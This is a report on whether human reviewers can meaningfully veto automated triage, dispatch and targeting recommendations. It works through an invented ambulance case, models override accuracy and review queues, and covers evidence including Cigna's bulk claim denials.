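# Meaningful human control over automated triage, dispatch and targeting: can a human veto work in practice?

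## What a human veto over an automated allocation is

A human veto over an automated allocation is a person's power to reject a software recommendation about who or what receives a scarce resource. Ambulance services, hospitals and transplant programmes use software to rank patients, and armed forces use it to rank targets. This report calls the software an allocation system and the person who may overrule it (a dispatcher, nurse, physician or officer) the reviewer. The reviewer nearly always has a formal veto, but most of the dispute is about whether the reviewer can use it in practice.

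Suppose a dispatcher has one free ambulance and two patients waiting. A 58-year-old man reports chest pain, and an 81-year-old woman has fallen in her kitchen. The software ranks the man first and proposes to send him the ambulance. The next crew will be free in about twenty minutes. But the dispatcher took the call from the woman's daughter and heard the woman slurring her speech in the background. Slurred speech can be a sign of stroke, and the dispatcher's on-screen form has no box for it.

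This invented case is simpler than the work of a real control room, but it includes the steps that matter. The dispatcher turned what two callers said into answers on a form. The software converted those answers into priority scores, using weights that somebody at the ambulance service or its supplier had chosen long before either call. It combined the scores with the ambulance's position and the driving times, ranked the two patients, and displayed a proposed pairing of crew and patient. If the dispatcher accepts, the crew gets an address and sets off. The dispatcher can still redirect the crew for a few minutes, but in practice cannot do so once the crew is treating the man.

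A person could step in at any of these points. The dispatcher could add a note to the form, if the software reads notes. The service could change the weights, which would help later patients but not this one. Only rejecting the pairing or diverting the crew counts as a veto, because each stops a particular recommendation before or while it takes effect.

Vetoing an allocation is harder than vetoing most other automated decisions. A bank clerk who overrules the software and grants a loan does not usually take the money from the next applicant, but the dispatcher who overrules the ranking makes the man with chest pain wait twenty minutes. Because every veto is also a decision against somebody, refusing when in doubt is not a safe rule. Both patients also wait while the dispatcher checks the ranking, even if it was right. A bank can reopen a file, but nobody can undo a stroke patient's twenty-minute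 delay or return a transplanted organ to the pool.

A veto over a military strike, unlike one in a dispatch control room, need not send the resource to someone else, because the officer can leave the weapon unused. The contrast is not perfect, since the aircraft may go on to the next target on the list, and soldiers under fire may be harmed by the delay. Still, refusing a strike can be a cautious choice in a way that refusing a dispatch is not. The difference matters because the vocabulary of human control comes largely from discussions of weapons.

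### In, on and out of the loop

Some of that vocabulary describes the person's role in the decision. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, follows military usage. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the decision. In an allocation, this means that nothing happens until the reviewer approves. A human "on the loop" can override the system at any time, but the system acts without waiting for approval. When humans are "off" or "out of" the loop, nobody can guide or stop the system once it is running.

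The difference is clearest when the dispatcher does nothing. If the dispatcher is in the loop, the crew can't leave without the dispatcher's approval, so the ambulance stays where it is and both patients wait. If the dispatcher is on the loop, the software sends the crew to the man after a fifteen-second countdown unless somebody objects. If the dispatcher is out of the loop, the software sends the crew without waiting for objections, and the dispatcher learns of the decision afterwards.

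These labels don't show whether the veto works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person seems able to influence a system but cannot make a relevant difference, such as when a stop button malfunctions or a workplace ignores the person's actions by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a decision is not automated merely because a human takes the final step. If the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, which some writers call "quasi-automation".

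EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation and frequently followed the score. This is only weak evidence that they deferred to the tool, since they would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Their decisions in cases where the score was wrong would be much stronger evidence.

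### Meaningful human control

A pseudo-option lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control". In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In a 2011 doctrine note, his ministry had called letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its sensors alone a small technical step, and had judged that this could be entirely legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, compared the two statements and asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the phrase.

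Article 36 named three requirements. The operator needs information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why the system suggested this particular object. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. The group considered it clearly not enough to set a mission's limits beforehand. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly in a briefing that, at a minimum, control has to be more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

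Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, started from two premises: most people reject a machine that applies force with no human control, and a person who presses "fire" at a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They then set out four elements of meaningful human control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the goal, the technology and the context; timely action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability. They allowed that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. The phrase "meaningful human control" has since had mixed success in diplomacy, where treaty talks now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but it has spread to medicine and self-driving cars.

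These lists set out what control needs but don't quite define it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory. They started from the free-will debate, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism beyond the brain to include the software, the interface and the operators, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

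The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The system must be such that it would register a relevant fact if that fact held, and would not if it did not hold. A system can get good results without passing this test. An image classifier separated wolves from huskies with great success, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

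The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but consider its use the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one intends harm, but the condition is not met because no single person understands both things.

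We can test tracking in the ambulance case by changing only whether the woman's speech is clear or slurred. The software ranks the man first either way, so the ranking alone doesn't respond to a reason that anyone in the service would think relevant. The software and the dispatcher together may do better, provided the dispatcher can act on what they heard over the phone. On this reading, the veto is one of the ways the whole system tracks reasons, and it contributes nothing if the dispatcher can't use it.

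The reasons a system tracks, however, can be those of designers or policy-makers rather than the dispatcher's. If the service has decided, for considered medical reasons, that chest pain goes first even where a stroke is possible, a ranking that follows this policy may be under meaningful human control even if the dispatcher disagrees with it.

Tracing can fail here as it can with the weapon. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the score leaves out speech but regards every dispatch as the dispatcher's decision, while the dispatcher expects to take the blame but assumes that the score accounts for stroke. Each meets only half of the condition. The service could fix this by training the dispatcher in what the score leaves out, or by making a medical director who understands the score answerable for it.

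Wood thinks tracking is too strict a requirement. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps a room comfortable for its owner. The owner is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature on a day when a colleague with a medical condition visits. In Wood's view, the device has failed to respond to a moral reason but is still under the control of the owner, who is at fault for forgetting the colleague. He concludes that people can control a system through limits they set beforehand, without anyone watching it run, and that some accounts of meaningful human control are disguised bans on autonomous systems. By his argument, the box missing from the ambulance service's form is due to the service's negligence, but the service still controls the system. That may be right about blame, but the woman on the kitchen floor still needs someone who can depart from the ranking now.

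A more general complaint is that meaningful human control can't be tested for, because nobody has defined its requirements precisely enough. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the term has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) argue from an engineering perspective that years of discussion have produced neither a shared definition nor concrete, testable requirements, and that people can argue endlessly about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training". Zgonnikov and Siebert, in their encyclopedia entry *Meaningful human control*, concede that making tracking and tracing less vague is very challenging.

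Roff and Moyes answer this complaint by saying that the word "meaningful" mainly marks work that policy-makers still have to do, and that where to draw the line is a political choice. This is a fair defence of a negotiating term, but it gives designers no standard to build to. Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to measure control instead. They divide it into three parts: whether the person in charge felt in control, as reported in questioning afterwards; whether the team's decisions followed official guidelines, as assessed by a supervisor or an expert; and whether the decisions matched the person's own moral values. In a simulated pandemic triage, the measures did detect differences between ways of dividing the work. They admit that agreement with guidelines is weak evidence, since a system can comply by coincidence. The complaint therefore seems only partly right. The ambulance case shows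 that one can check whether a ranking changes when a fact changes, and whether any named person meets both halves of the tracing condition. It is still unsettled how many facts the ranking must respond to and how good the person's understanding must be.

### Four conditions for a usable veto

A veto is narrower than human control in general, and its requirements are easier to state. Sterz and colleagues propose that a person oversees a system effectively only with causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Adapting these conditions to an allocation, a reviewer needs time, information, independent judgement, and authority that takes effect when used. Time is listed separately because waiting can itself cause harm.

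The person with the veto needs enough time to notice a doubtful recommendation, examine it and act while the outcome can still be changed. If the software sends the crew after fifteen seconds and the dispatcher needs forty to compare the two calls, even a dispatcher with good judgment will lose the chance to veto before finishing the comparison.

If a colleague had taken the daughter's call, the dispatcher would have had plenty of time and two scores to look at, but no reason to doubt either. The relevant information is whatever would show the dispatcher that this recommendation is wrong and what to do instead. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, so the dispatcher does not need to understand the mathematics of the score but has to know that it leaves out speech.

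A dispatcher with both may still assume that the software has somehow allowed for stroke, and let the ambulance go to the man. This is automation bias, which means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though it is better than the available alternative. A dispatcher who distrusts the software on principle would send the ambulance to the woman, and would have done so even if her speech had been perfectly clear. Experiments have documented both tendencies. Independent judgement means weighing the recommendation as evidence and deciding each case on its facts. It also requires attention, which declines during monotonous work.

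Finally, the dispatcher's decision has to change where the ambulance goes. The dispatcher has no veto if pressing "reject" makes the software recalculate from the same scores and propose the same pairing, or if a supervisor has ordered staff to follow the ranking. Liu and Xu similarly argue that a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to make a correction that takes effect. EDPS cites the English exams regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. EDPS also notes that reviewers with the authority to override a recommendation may hold back because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

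Each condition is necessary for a veto to correct errors other than by luck. A dispatcher who overruled the software at random would catch some mistakes, but would spoil good recommendations at the same rate. Modest weaknesses in the conditions also multiply. Suppose that, out of 100 wrong recommendations, the reviewer has enough time in 90 per cent, the necessary information in 90 per cent of those, sound judgement in 90 per cent of what remains, and effective authority in 90 per cent of the rest. The reviewer then corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 of the 100. Perfecting any one condition raises the figure only to about 73, and if any condition is never met, the figure falls to zero. Improving one condition can also weaken another. For example, another screen of information about the woman's fall takes time to read, and both patients wait while the dispatcher reads it.

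## When overriding the system improves the allocation

An ambulance service whose dispatchers can veto the software's recommendations still has to find out whether the vetoes help patients. The number of overrides is the easiest figure to collect, but it isn't enough to show this. If dispatchers reject 10 of 1,000 recommendations, the software may have made 10 errors, all of which the dispatchers caught, or 100 errors, of which tired or hurried dispatchers let at least 90 through.

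Between 2014 and 2019, according to the civil-society yearbook GISWatch, Polish job centres used software that scored unemployed people and sorted them into profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, mostly because they lacked time to consider the details but also because they feared repercussions from supervisors. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The low override rate therefore probably reflects a lack of time and authority more than the quality of the profiles, although none of these figures shows how many profiles were wrong.

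A high number of overrides is just as ambiguous. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, physicians overrode 78 per cent of 4,120 software warnings about drugs and kidney function. Researchers read the records behind 289 of these overrides and judged only 85 appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 warnings about drugs for which doctors often dismissed warnings. Here, by contrast, only 28 warnings were clinically relevant, so a doctor who overrode all 382 would have been right more than nine times in ten. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) therefore set out to review both how often overrides happened and whether they were appropriate.

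The 382 warnings included 182 that doctors had not overridden. Any audit of a veto needs such cases, because a reviewer who misses an error accepts the recommendation that contains it.

### The break-even condition

Four quantities determine how a veto affects accuracy. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides (the catch rate), and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides (the false override rate). Let g be the chance that the reviewer's replacement for a wrong recommendation is right.

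The system is wrong in a share e of all cases. The reviewer overrides c of those and replaces g of the overridden ones correctly, so the veto corrects e·c·g of all cases. In the other 1 − e the system is right, and the reviewer spoils f of those. If each case has only one right answer, then

change in accuracy = e·c·g − (1 − e)·f

The veto improves accuracy when the first term is larger. Dividing both terms by e·f gives the break-even condition:

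c·g / f > (1 − e) / e

The left side measures how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones and corrects the wrong ones. The right side is the odds that a recommendation is correct. With two patients and one ambulance, g is 1, because rejecting one patient means choosing the other. With thirty callers waiting, g can be lower, because a dispatcher may rightly reject the first choice and still pick the wrong replacement.

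Here are four invented runs of 1,000 cases each, all with a catch rate of 40 per cent and g = 1:

| System error rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Errors created | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 90.0% → 89.5% |
| 2% | 5% | 8 | 49 | 98.0% → 93.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 40 | 9 | 90.0% → 93.1% |
| 2% | 1% | 8 | about 10 | 98.0% → 97.8% |

The dispatcher in the first row catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejects only 5 per cent of the good recommendations, yet lowers accuracy from 90 to 89.5 per cent. With 100 bad recommendations and 900 good ones, those rates mean 40 errors corrected and 45 introduced, for a total of 85 overrides. A dispatcher who caught 85 of the 100 errors and rejected no good recommendations would also make 85 overrides, but would raise accuracy to 98.5 per cent.

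The two rates are linked. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treat oversight as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer looks for cues that an output is wrong. Signal detection theory separates the ability to recognise an error from the readiness to object. A dispatcher who objects on slighter suspicion catches more errors but also overrides more good recommendations. In the textbook version of the theory, where suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect outputs, the dispatcher in the first row could cut false overrides from 5 to 1 per cent by requiring stronger grounds to object. The catch rate would fall from 40 to about 17 per cent, so the dispatcher would correct about 17 errors and create 9, a net gain instead of the original small loss.

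The fewer errors a system makes, the harder it is to justify a veto on grounds of accuracy. For a veto to improve accuracy, c·g must be more than 9 times f at an error rate of 10 per cent, more than 49 times f at 2 per cent, and more than 999 times f at 0.1 per cent. The dispatcher who clearly improved accuracy in the third row slightly lowers it in the fourth, with the same skill. These figures quantify an objection that Sterz and colleagues report, which is that organisations adopt many of these systems because they expect them to decide better than experts.

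The argument assumes, however, that the catch rate stays the same as the system improves. It might fall, because the remaining errors are subtle or because the reviewer has stopped expecting any. It could also rise, for example if the supplier fixes every fault in the ambulance software except its failure to account for slurred speech. A dispatcher who listened to the call is well placed to catch the few errors that remain.

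### Errors of unequal harm

Accuracy also weights all errors equally, though few dispatchers would consider them equally bad. Let w be the average harm of the errors that the veto corrects, divided by the average harm of those it creates. The veto then reduces harm if w·c·g / f > (1 − e) / e. In the second row of the table, where the dispatcher corrects 8 errors and creates 49, w must be at least a little over 6 for the veto to reduce harm. If the corrected errors are typically missed strokes and the created ones are typically short waits for people with sprained ankles, the veto may well be worth keeping even though it lowers accuracy by four points.

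A single grave case can decide whether the veto prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose that one of the 8 corrected errors is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The veto then prevents 107 units of harm and causes 49. But if one of the 49 errors it creates is equally grave, it causes 148 units and again does more harm than it prevents. The chance that a human will catch a catastrophic mistake therefore doesn't justify a veto on its own, since the human might also cause one. Because such errors are rare, a service would need many cases to learn which happens more often. The formula also leaves out the delay that checking causes.

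### What experiments have found

Most experiments don't report catch rates and false override rates separately, but many compare people alone, software alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results bear fairly directly on a veto.

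The combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a dispatcher does. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

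Two of the tasks Vaccaro and colleagues discuss came from the same experimental design, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with AI advice. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice. With e at 27 per cent, c·g had to exceed 2.7 times f for overrides to improve on the AI alone. The hotel judges did not meet that condition. The bird judges scored 17 points higher than the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits these results.

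Most of that AI predates today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations, though only 171 effect sizes allowed that comparison. Removing outlying experiments reduced this gap to 0.20. Results were better where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that the division of labour was the cause. People also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement between the two reviews is still notable because they share almost no studies. Neither review tested ambulance software, and the newer one excludes simple predictive models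 and rule-based aids.

The clearest evidence on what happens as a system improves comes from fact-checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 members of the public to judge 30 statements each as true or false, after showing them how likely OpenAI's GPT-4o thought each statement was to be true. Participants did better than the AI when it was unsure, and were right 62 per cent of the time when it gave even odds. When it was confident, they would have done better to follow it, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

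In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used these responses to predict how the same human behaviour would affect accuracy with a newer model. With GPT-4o, giving people the final say on every statement yields a predicted accuracy of 74.1 per cent, against 73.3 for the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, it yields 83.0 per cent, against 86.4 for the AI alone. People still improve accuracy slightly if they decide only the cases where the AI is unsure.

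These are predictions, and they assume that people react to a stated probability the same way whichever model produced it. The participants were laypeople, and trained dispatchers may judge their own knowledge better. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors by hand and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. A service that audits overrides against a flawed record could count a good veto as a mistake.

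### How a veto changes with use

A reviewer's catch rate on the first day may not last until the hundredth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates two effects that a short experiment does not distinguish. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when a person first sees the algorithm's advice. The habituation effect is the further change from having seen advice on every earlier case. Their sum, the global effect, is the difference in outcomes between constant assistance and none. Suppose advice initially raises dispatchers' accuracy by 6 points, but habituation then lowers it by 8. A one-day trial would measure a gain of 6 points, but the dispatchers' accuracy would eventually be 2 points lower than without the software.

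They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who lose the advice after long use with people who never had it. If the effect is negative, the staff have lost skill. A reviewer who can no longer judge a case unaided has little basis for vetoing a recommendation.

With experience, reviewers may slide into automation bias. They may instead see the software err and start to ignore it even when it is right, which is one form of alert fatigue. Or they may learn when to trust it, in which case a short trial understates the value of their veto. Many trials can't distinguish these patterns. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 measured whether its effect changed with exposure. The median trial had each person make 28 decisions. At an error rate of 2 per cent, more than half of reviewers would see no errors in 28 cases. Experimenters can plant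 extra errors, but then participants work with a less reliable system than the one the service will use.

Some trials give the same person both assisted and unassisted cases. Each participant then gets less exposure to the advice than in full use, and carries habits from the assisted cases into later ones. In a simple model of alert fatigue with a better-than-chance algorithm, such a trial makes the advice look more useful than it would be in constant use. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some staff always get advice, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. This isolates each effect but can require many participants. In one simulation, where full exposure made people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with the algorithm, the staggered design needed more than about 830 people to estimate the overall effect more accurately than the mixed one.

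Shared resources make the effect of an override even harder to measure. A dispatcher who diverts an ambulance changes what is available to the dispatcher at the next desk, so a trial can't treat the two dispatchers as independent subjects. Wang and Baiocchi recognise this problem for intensive-care beds and suggest randomising whole sites. With that design, an ambulance service would need several control rooms to test one veto.

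### Reasons other than accuracy

A veto may be worth having even if it corrects no more errors than it creates. The EDPS considers oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and includes fairness and accountability among those outcomes.

One reason a human override can improve the allocation is that it makes someone responsible for the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses people in India whom ration shops refused food under Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. No identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal. A shopkeeper with the power to hand over the food anyway would have had to decide whether to do so and answer for the decision.

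Being heard also matters. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that unemployed people in Poland and Austria could not question or appeal the profile that the software assigned to them. Even if the profile is accurate, a person in that position has no chance to explain what the form left out. The daughter in the ambulance case can reasonably expect somebody to consider her account of her mother's fall, whether or not it changes the ranking.

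The third reason is legitimacy. Citizens may accept a public service's right to make them wait only if someone who works for that service, and is accountable to them through it, takes responsibility for the decision. This argument holds only if the veto works. If people trust the service because it tells them a dispatcher can overrule the software, but in practice the dispatcher cannot, the service has misled them.

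The reply to all three arguments is that a veto that lowers accuracy harms people whom an audit could name. In the second row of the table, 49 patients in every 1,000 lose a correct allocation because a dispatcher intervened, and 8 gain one. It is hard to justify a twenty-minute wait to a man having a heart attack on the grounds that the veto makes the system more legitimate.

Not all of these goods require a veto. A service can make a medical director answerable for the ranking, and a job centre can hear an appeal next week and change the profile. But an appeal comes too late for a stroke patient, so the case for letting somebody respond at once is strongest in emergencies, where wrongly overriding the software can also do the most harm. The reasons other than accuracy seem sufficient to keep a veto that loses few correct allocations, such as the one in the fourth row, which loses about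 two in 1,000. They are much weaker reasons to keep the one in the second row, which loses 41.

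## Time: how many recommendations a person can review

A dispatcher can catch errors only in the recommendations that they have time to examine. A simple division gives the limit:

review time per case = total reviewer time / number of recommendations

Suppose three dispatchers can each spend 40 minutes of every hour checking the software's recommendations, or 120 minutes in all. If the software makes 60 recommendations an hour, they can spend two minutes on each. If a new version reranks the waiting patients after every new call and makes 240 recommendations an hour, they can spend 30 seconds on each. The software needs little extra computing to make the additional 180, but the dispatchers still have only 120 minutes. The same calculation applies to lists of military targets, where the time officers spent on each target is in dispute.

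Good software can shorten a proper review, for instance by putting both callers' answers on one screen. But it doesn't shorten the recording when the dispatcher has to replay 20 seconds of a call to hear whether a woman is slurring her speech.

### How a queue builds up

Dividing the hours evenly is also too optimistic, because recommendations arrive in bursts. Suppose one nurse checks the software's recommendations for less urgent ambulance calls, and no crew leaves until the nurse approves. Let λ be the average number of recommendations that arrive per hour, and μ the average number the nurse can review per hour when there is always another one waiting. In the standard model of a queue with a single server, the average wait before a review begins is

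λ / (μ(μ − λ))

If a review takes two minutes on average, μ is 30. The formula then gives the waits in the third column:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the nurse is busy | Average wait before review | Reviews finished within five minutes of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 39% |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes | 8% |

Five more recommendations an hour make the average wait seven times as long, because the nurse's spare capacity, μ − λ, falls from six reviews an hour to one. The nurse can't save idle time for the next burst of arrivals, so a backlog clears only as fast as the spare capacity allows. At 30 arrivals an hour or more, it never reliably clears. At the lower arrival rate, the nurse is idle for one minute in five. That slack keeps the average wait down to eight minutes, though a manager may think it wasteful.

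The model assumes that recommendations arrive at random, that the nurse takes them in order, and that review times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution). If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise steeply near full capacity. The figures are long-run averages, so a single busy hour wouldn't produce a 58-minute wait.

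Nurses have a strong reason to hurry because they know the people in the queue are sick. At 29 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from two minutes to 90 seconds raises μ to 40 and cuts the average wait from 58 minutes to about four. Suppose that the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and that the shorter review reduces the share of errors the nurse catches from 40 to 20 per cent. The nurse then misses one more error roughly every hour and three-quarters, and in that time about 50 patients wait an average of 54 minutes less. Many nurses would accept that exchange, and they might be right to. But they may keep shortening reviews after it has stopped being worthwhile, because they can see the queue on the screen but not the errors they miss.

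The nurse could instead accept nine of the 29 recommendations unread and spend the full two minutes on each of the other 20. The average wait for those 20 is also four minutes. Even if the nurse picks the nine at random, the catch rate over all 29 is about 28 per cent, which is better than the 20 per cent assumed for hurried reviews. It would be higher if the nurse could tell which nine were probably right. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking study, participants did better than the AI only when its confidence was low. This suggests skipping the nine recommendations with the highest confidence ratings, provided that those ratings are reliable.

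### The time left for a veto

Even a careful review can finish too late. A nurse may examine a recommendation for two minutes and reject it ten minutes after the crew reached the patient.

If the nurse is in the loop, the veto doesn't expire, but every patient must wait for the nurse to review the recommendation. Putting the nurse on the loop removes that wait but sets a time limit on the veto. Suppose a review takes two minutes, the software sends each crew at once, and the nurse has five minutes to divert it. The last column of the table shows that, at 24 arrivals an hour, the nurse finishes only 39 per cent of reviews before the window closes. A nurse who would catch 40 per cent of errors with enough time therefore stops about 16 per cent of them. At 29 arrivals an hour, the nurse stops about 3 per cent.

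The nurse could do better than the table shows by skipping recommendations whose window has closed. Still, a service that tests its five-minute window on one nurse with one case will badly overestimate how often the veto works on a busy night, because the window has to cover the time a recommendation waits as well as the review.

Whether to act at once or wait for approval depends partly on whether the action can be reversed. An ambulance service has good reason to send the crew at once, since a crew on the road can turn round. A transplant programme has better reason to require approval first, since it can't reverse an allocation.

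### Judgement under time pressure

Saving 30 seconds halved the invented nurse's catch rate. There is little evidence on whether real reviewers lose that much. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

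Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA to test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI support, or about 7 per cent, participants who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer, while in 29 others it led them from a wrong answer to a right one. But the AI's advice reduced the average error over all the images, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

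Time pressure didn't change how often participants gave up a good judgement for bad advice. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. But the average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimate with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference.

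A larger error makes no difference to a laboratory that asks only whether a sample is above or below 25 per cent, since the answer is wrong either way. It would matter more in a ranking, where it can push a patient further down the list. The increase in error size is also less certain than the change in reliance, because it comes from two groups of 19 cases, so few that Rosbach and colleagues could only describe them. The equal counts do not rule out harm from time pressure either. Even if the 560 assessments are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus four percentage points, so the countdown could have raised the rate from 7 to 11 per cent without the experiment detecting it.

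The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate of giving way to wrong advice must be higher. However, some of the 38 changes may not be due to the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and nobody repeated the task unaided. The participants were volunteers from a professional network and had no clinical information about the samples. The countdown also differed from the usual pressure in pathology, which comes from the number of cases still to do.

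Other experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people relied on it more when short of time, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that they relied on it less. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, and those with less time were less able to move away from its suggestion. None of these findings gives the catch rate at 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, which a service would need to know to decide how many recommendations to give each nurse.

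### Cigna's bulk review of claims

The best-documented case of very short review comes from health insurance and involved no emergency. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients had already had their tests and treatments, so the doctors were deciding only whether Cigna would pay.

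In Cigna's process, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as grounds for it. If the two don't match, the denial goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many states require such a review before an insurer refuses payment on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

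Reviewing 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, and 10,000 hours at two minutes each, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. The totals for individual doctors also imply very short reviews, without relying on the 1.2-second average. One director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would allow ten seconds for each if the director did nothing else for about 340 working hours.

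The reviews were fast to keep costs down. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, having until then paid every claim for it without review. It estimated that the change, which it went on to make, would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so with ordinary reviews the new denials would probably have cost more than they saved.

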